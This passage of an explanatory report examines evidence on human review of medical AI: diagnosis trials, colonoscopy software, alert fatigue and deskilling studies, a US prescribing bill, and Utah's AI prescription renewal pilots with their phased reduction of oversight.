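In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether a better procedure would help. They used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions and the same six cases as Goh and colleagues. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case. The AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised both sets of diagnoses, and the clinician gave a final answer. Of the seventy clinicians, some saw the AI's assessment before giving their own and others saw it afterwards.

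| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with their usual sources | 75% |
| Clinicians who gave their own assessment first | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's assessment first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The procedure removed most of the gap that Goh and colleagues had found. However, the clinicians who scored 82% were the same ones whose first answers had scored 75%, so part of their improvement may come from taking a second look at the case. After these clinicians saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The AI was usually right on these six cases, so the trial provides little evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

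### When the pair does better than either alone

A doctor and a model together can be more accurate than either alone only if the doctor corrects more errors than he or she adds. Suppose the model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the doctor would have been right in five of the other ten. A doctor who always knew when to disagree would get 95 right. One who corrected three errors but overruled five correct answers would get 88 right, fewer than the model alone.

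The combined plans in the NOHARM study suggest that such a gain is possible, but the researchers only calculated the plans' scores, and no physician achieved the gain in practice.

Colonoscopy is a more practical example. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of examinations with the software and 36.7% without it. The software can't examine a patient by itself, so a doctor using it necessarily does better than the software alone. In a trial at Zhou's own hospital, however, the detection rate was 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without it.

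The software in these trials had a narrow task that made its output easy to review. It marked places the doctor might have overlooked, and the doctor could then inspect the tissue directly. Dismissing a false mark usually took a few seconds. A chatbot's diagnosis can't be checked as quickly, because the doctor has to weigh it against everything known about the patient.

### What a reviewer needs

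A reviewer needs information from outside the model to catch its errors. A radiologist who suspects a false detail in a rebuilt MRI image can look at another sequence, but a doctor who reads only a model's summary of a record can't see what the summary left out. When software writes the note of a consultation, clinicians mainly have their memory to check it against, and AHRQ says they may remember less about the patient than if they had written the note themselves.

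The model's assessment also has to be independent of the doctor's. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI was given the clinician's assessment first, and in 3% when it was not. An AI that repeats a doctor's mistaken diagnosis can't correct it, and may make the doctor more confident in it.

Clinicians need enough time and attention to catch errors. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* compared 1,700 examinations at a Montreal hospital, done with and without alert software. With the software, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three examinations of the day but only 39.9% of later ones. Without it, the figures were 39.4% and 40.9%. The software's benefit therefore disappeared after the first three examinations, perhaps because the doctors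 had tired of the alerts. This was not a planned experiment on fatigue, and the patients seen later in the day may have differed.

Clinicians also have to be able to see an error to catch it, and explanations help only if they look at them. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes a cancer prediction tool that displays the most similar past patients, which could help a doctor judge a prediction. The people who helped build the tool liked the display, but other users ignored it. The team saw clinicians trust the tool's predictions unconditionally, including some that the team knew were wrong. This was an informal observation, not a measured rate.

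### Whether AI help erodes skill

A doctor who rarely works without a model may become worse at spotting its mistakes. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a decline at four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. Doctors then had the software for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

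The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before they started using AI and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

The study does not establish that the software caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have changed the mix of patients and the doctors' workload. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

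Even with the software switched on, doctors in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. Loss of skill could explain this, but so could a change in the patients or the workload that lowered detection rates both with and without the software.

A later study with a better design found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) planned their comparison in advance and followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

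| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed clearly from its starting point, after adjustment for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies counted different growths. Some of the less experienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase.

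The Norwegian result makes a rapid loss of skill less likely. Neither study covers doctors who use AI for many years, or trainees who have never worked without it.

### Prescribing without a reviewer: the House bill

If review is burdensome and often fails, one response is to remove it where the model is good enough. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US House of Representatives, takes this approach. It would let an AI system count as a practitioner who may prescribe a drug if state law authorises the system to prescribe it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the system. Gershenson responded to the bill by arguing for permanent human supervision.

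The bill could help people who can't easily see a doctor, and each state could decide how much to allow. But it sets no maximum error rate and does not require anyone to review the prescriptions. Most of the protection would come from the FDA, which clears most AI devices without a trial of their effect on patients. AI in Medicine cites a 2025 comment by Gilbert, Dai and Mathias, who objected that the proposal coincided with haphazard cuts at the agency.

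No system has prescribed under the bill, so there are no results from it. The bill had not become law by July 2026, when the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws did not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

### Utah's prescription renewals

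Utah went further in January 2026, when it began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy terms, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Associated Press reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

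The software can renew a prescription from a licensed clinician for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new treatment. It covers only about 190 common drugs, which include psychiatric medicines and birth control but no injections. It verifies the patient's identity, checks for reasons not to give the drug and passes uncertain cases to a clinician, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026).

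The plan reduces human review in three phases. In the first phase, doctors check every decision. In the second, the company checks 10% of cases, and in the third, a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported seven months after the launch that the pilot was still in its first phase.

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. The software did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases. Doctors agreed with 69% of those decisions and considered the rest too cautious.

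These figures are encouraging but weak evidence of safety. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal from information the software had gathered. The figures also measure agreement, not what happened to patients. If a patient failed to mention a new symptom or another medicine, both the software and the doctor could miss it. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. This would give the reviewer some of the independent information that a review needs.

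The number of patients is also small. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, doctors review the cases of 250 patients at the start. Even if they found no serious errors in those cases, the rule of three would show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate of serious errors was below about 1.2%.

Reviewers who check 10% of cases could miss serious errors for a long time. Suppose the software makes 10,000 renewals, of which ten are dangerous. The chance that the sample contains none of the ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the reviewers recognise only 30% of the dangerous renewals they see, the chance that they find none rises to about 74%.

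The argument for the pilot is that patients are also harmed when they run out of medicine. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, says that 125,000 people in the United States die preventable deaths each year because they don't take their medication, and that difficulty getting the prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. Both figures come from the company, and neither is an estimate of how many deaths automated renewal would prevent. Still, renewals are a sensible place to test automation, because continuing a blood pressure drug that a patient already tolerates is usually less risky than choosing a new one.

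In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, saying it had learned of the programme only after launch. State officials replied that they vet each company's safety plan thoroughly, and have since set up a joint working group with the board. The state's AI office has also begun an independent review of the results.

Utah expanded the programme in October 2026, before the first pilot had shown that renewal without review is safe. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. According to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), the programme now includes pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The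 new uses include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the expansion brings in outside evaluators, so the state will no longer have to rely only on the companies' own doctors to judge the software.
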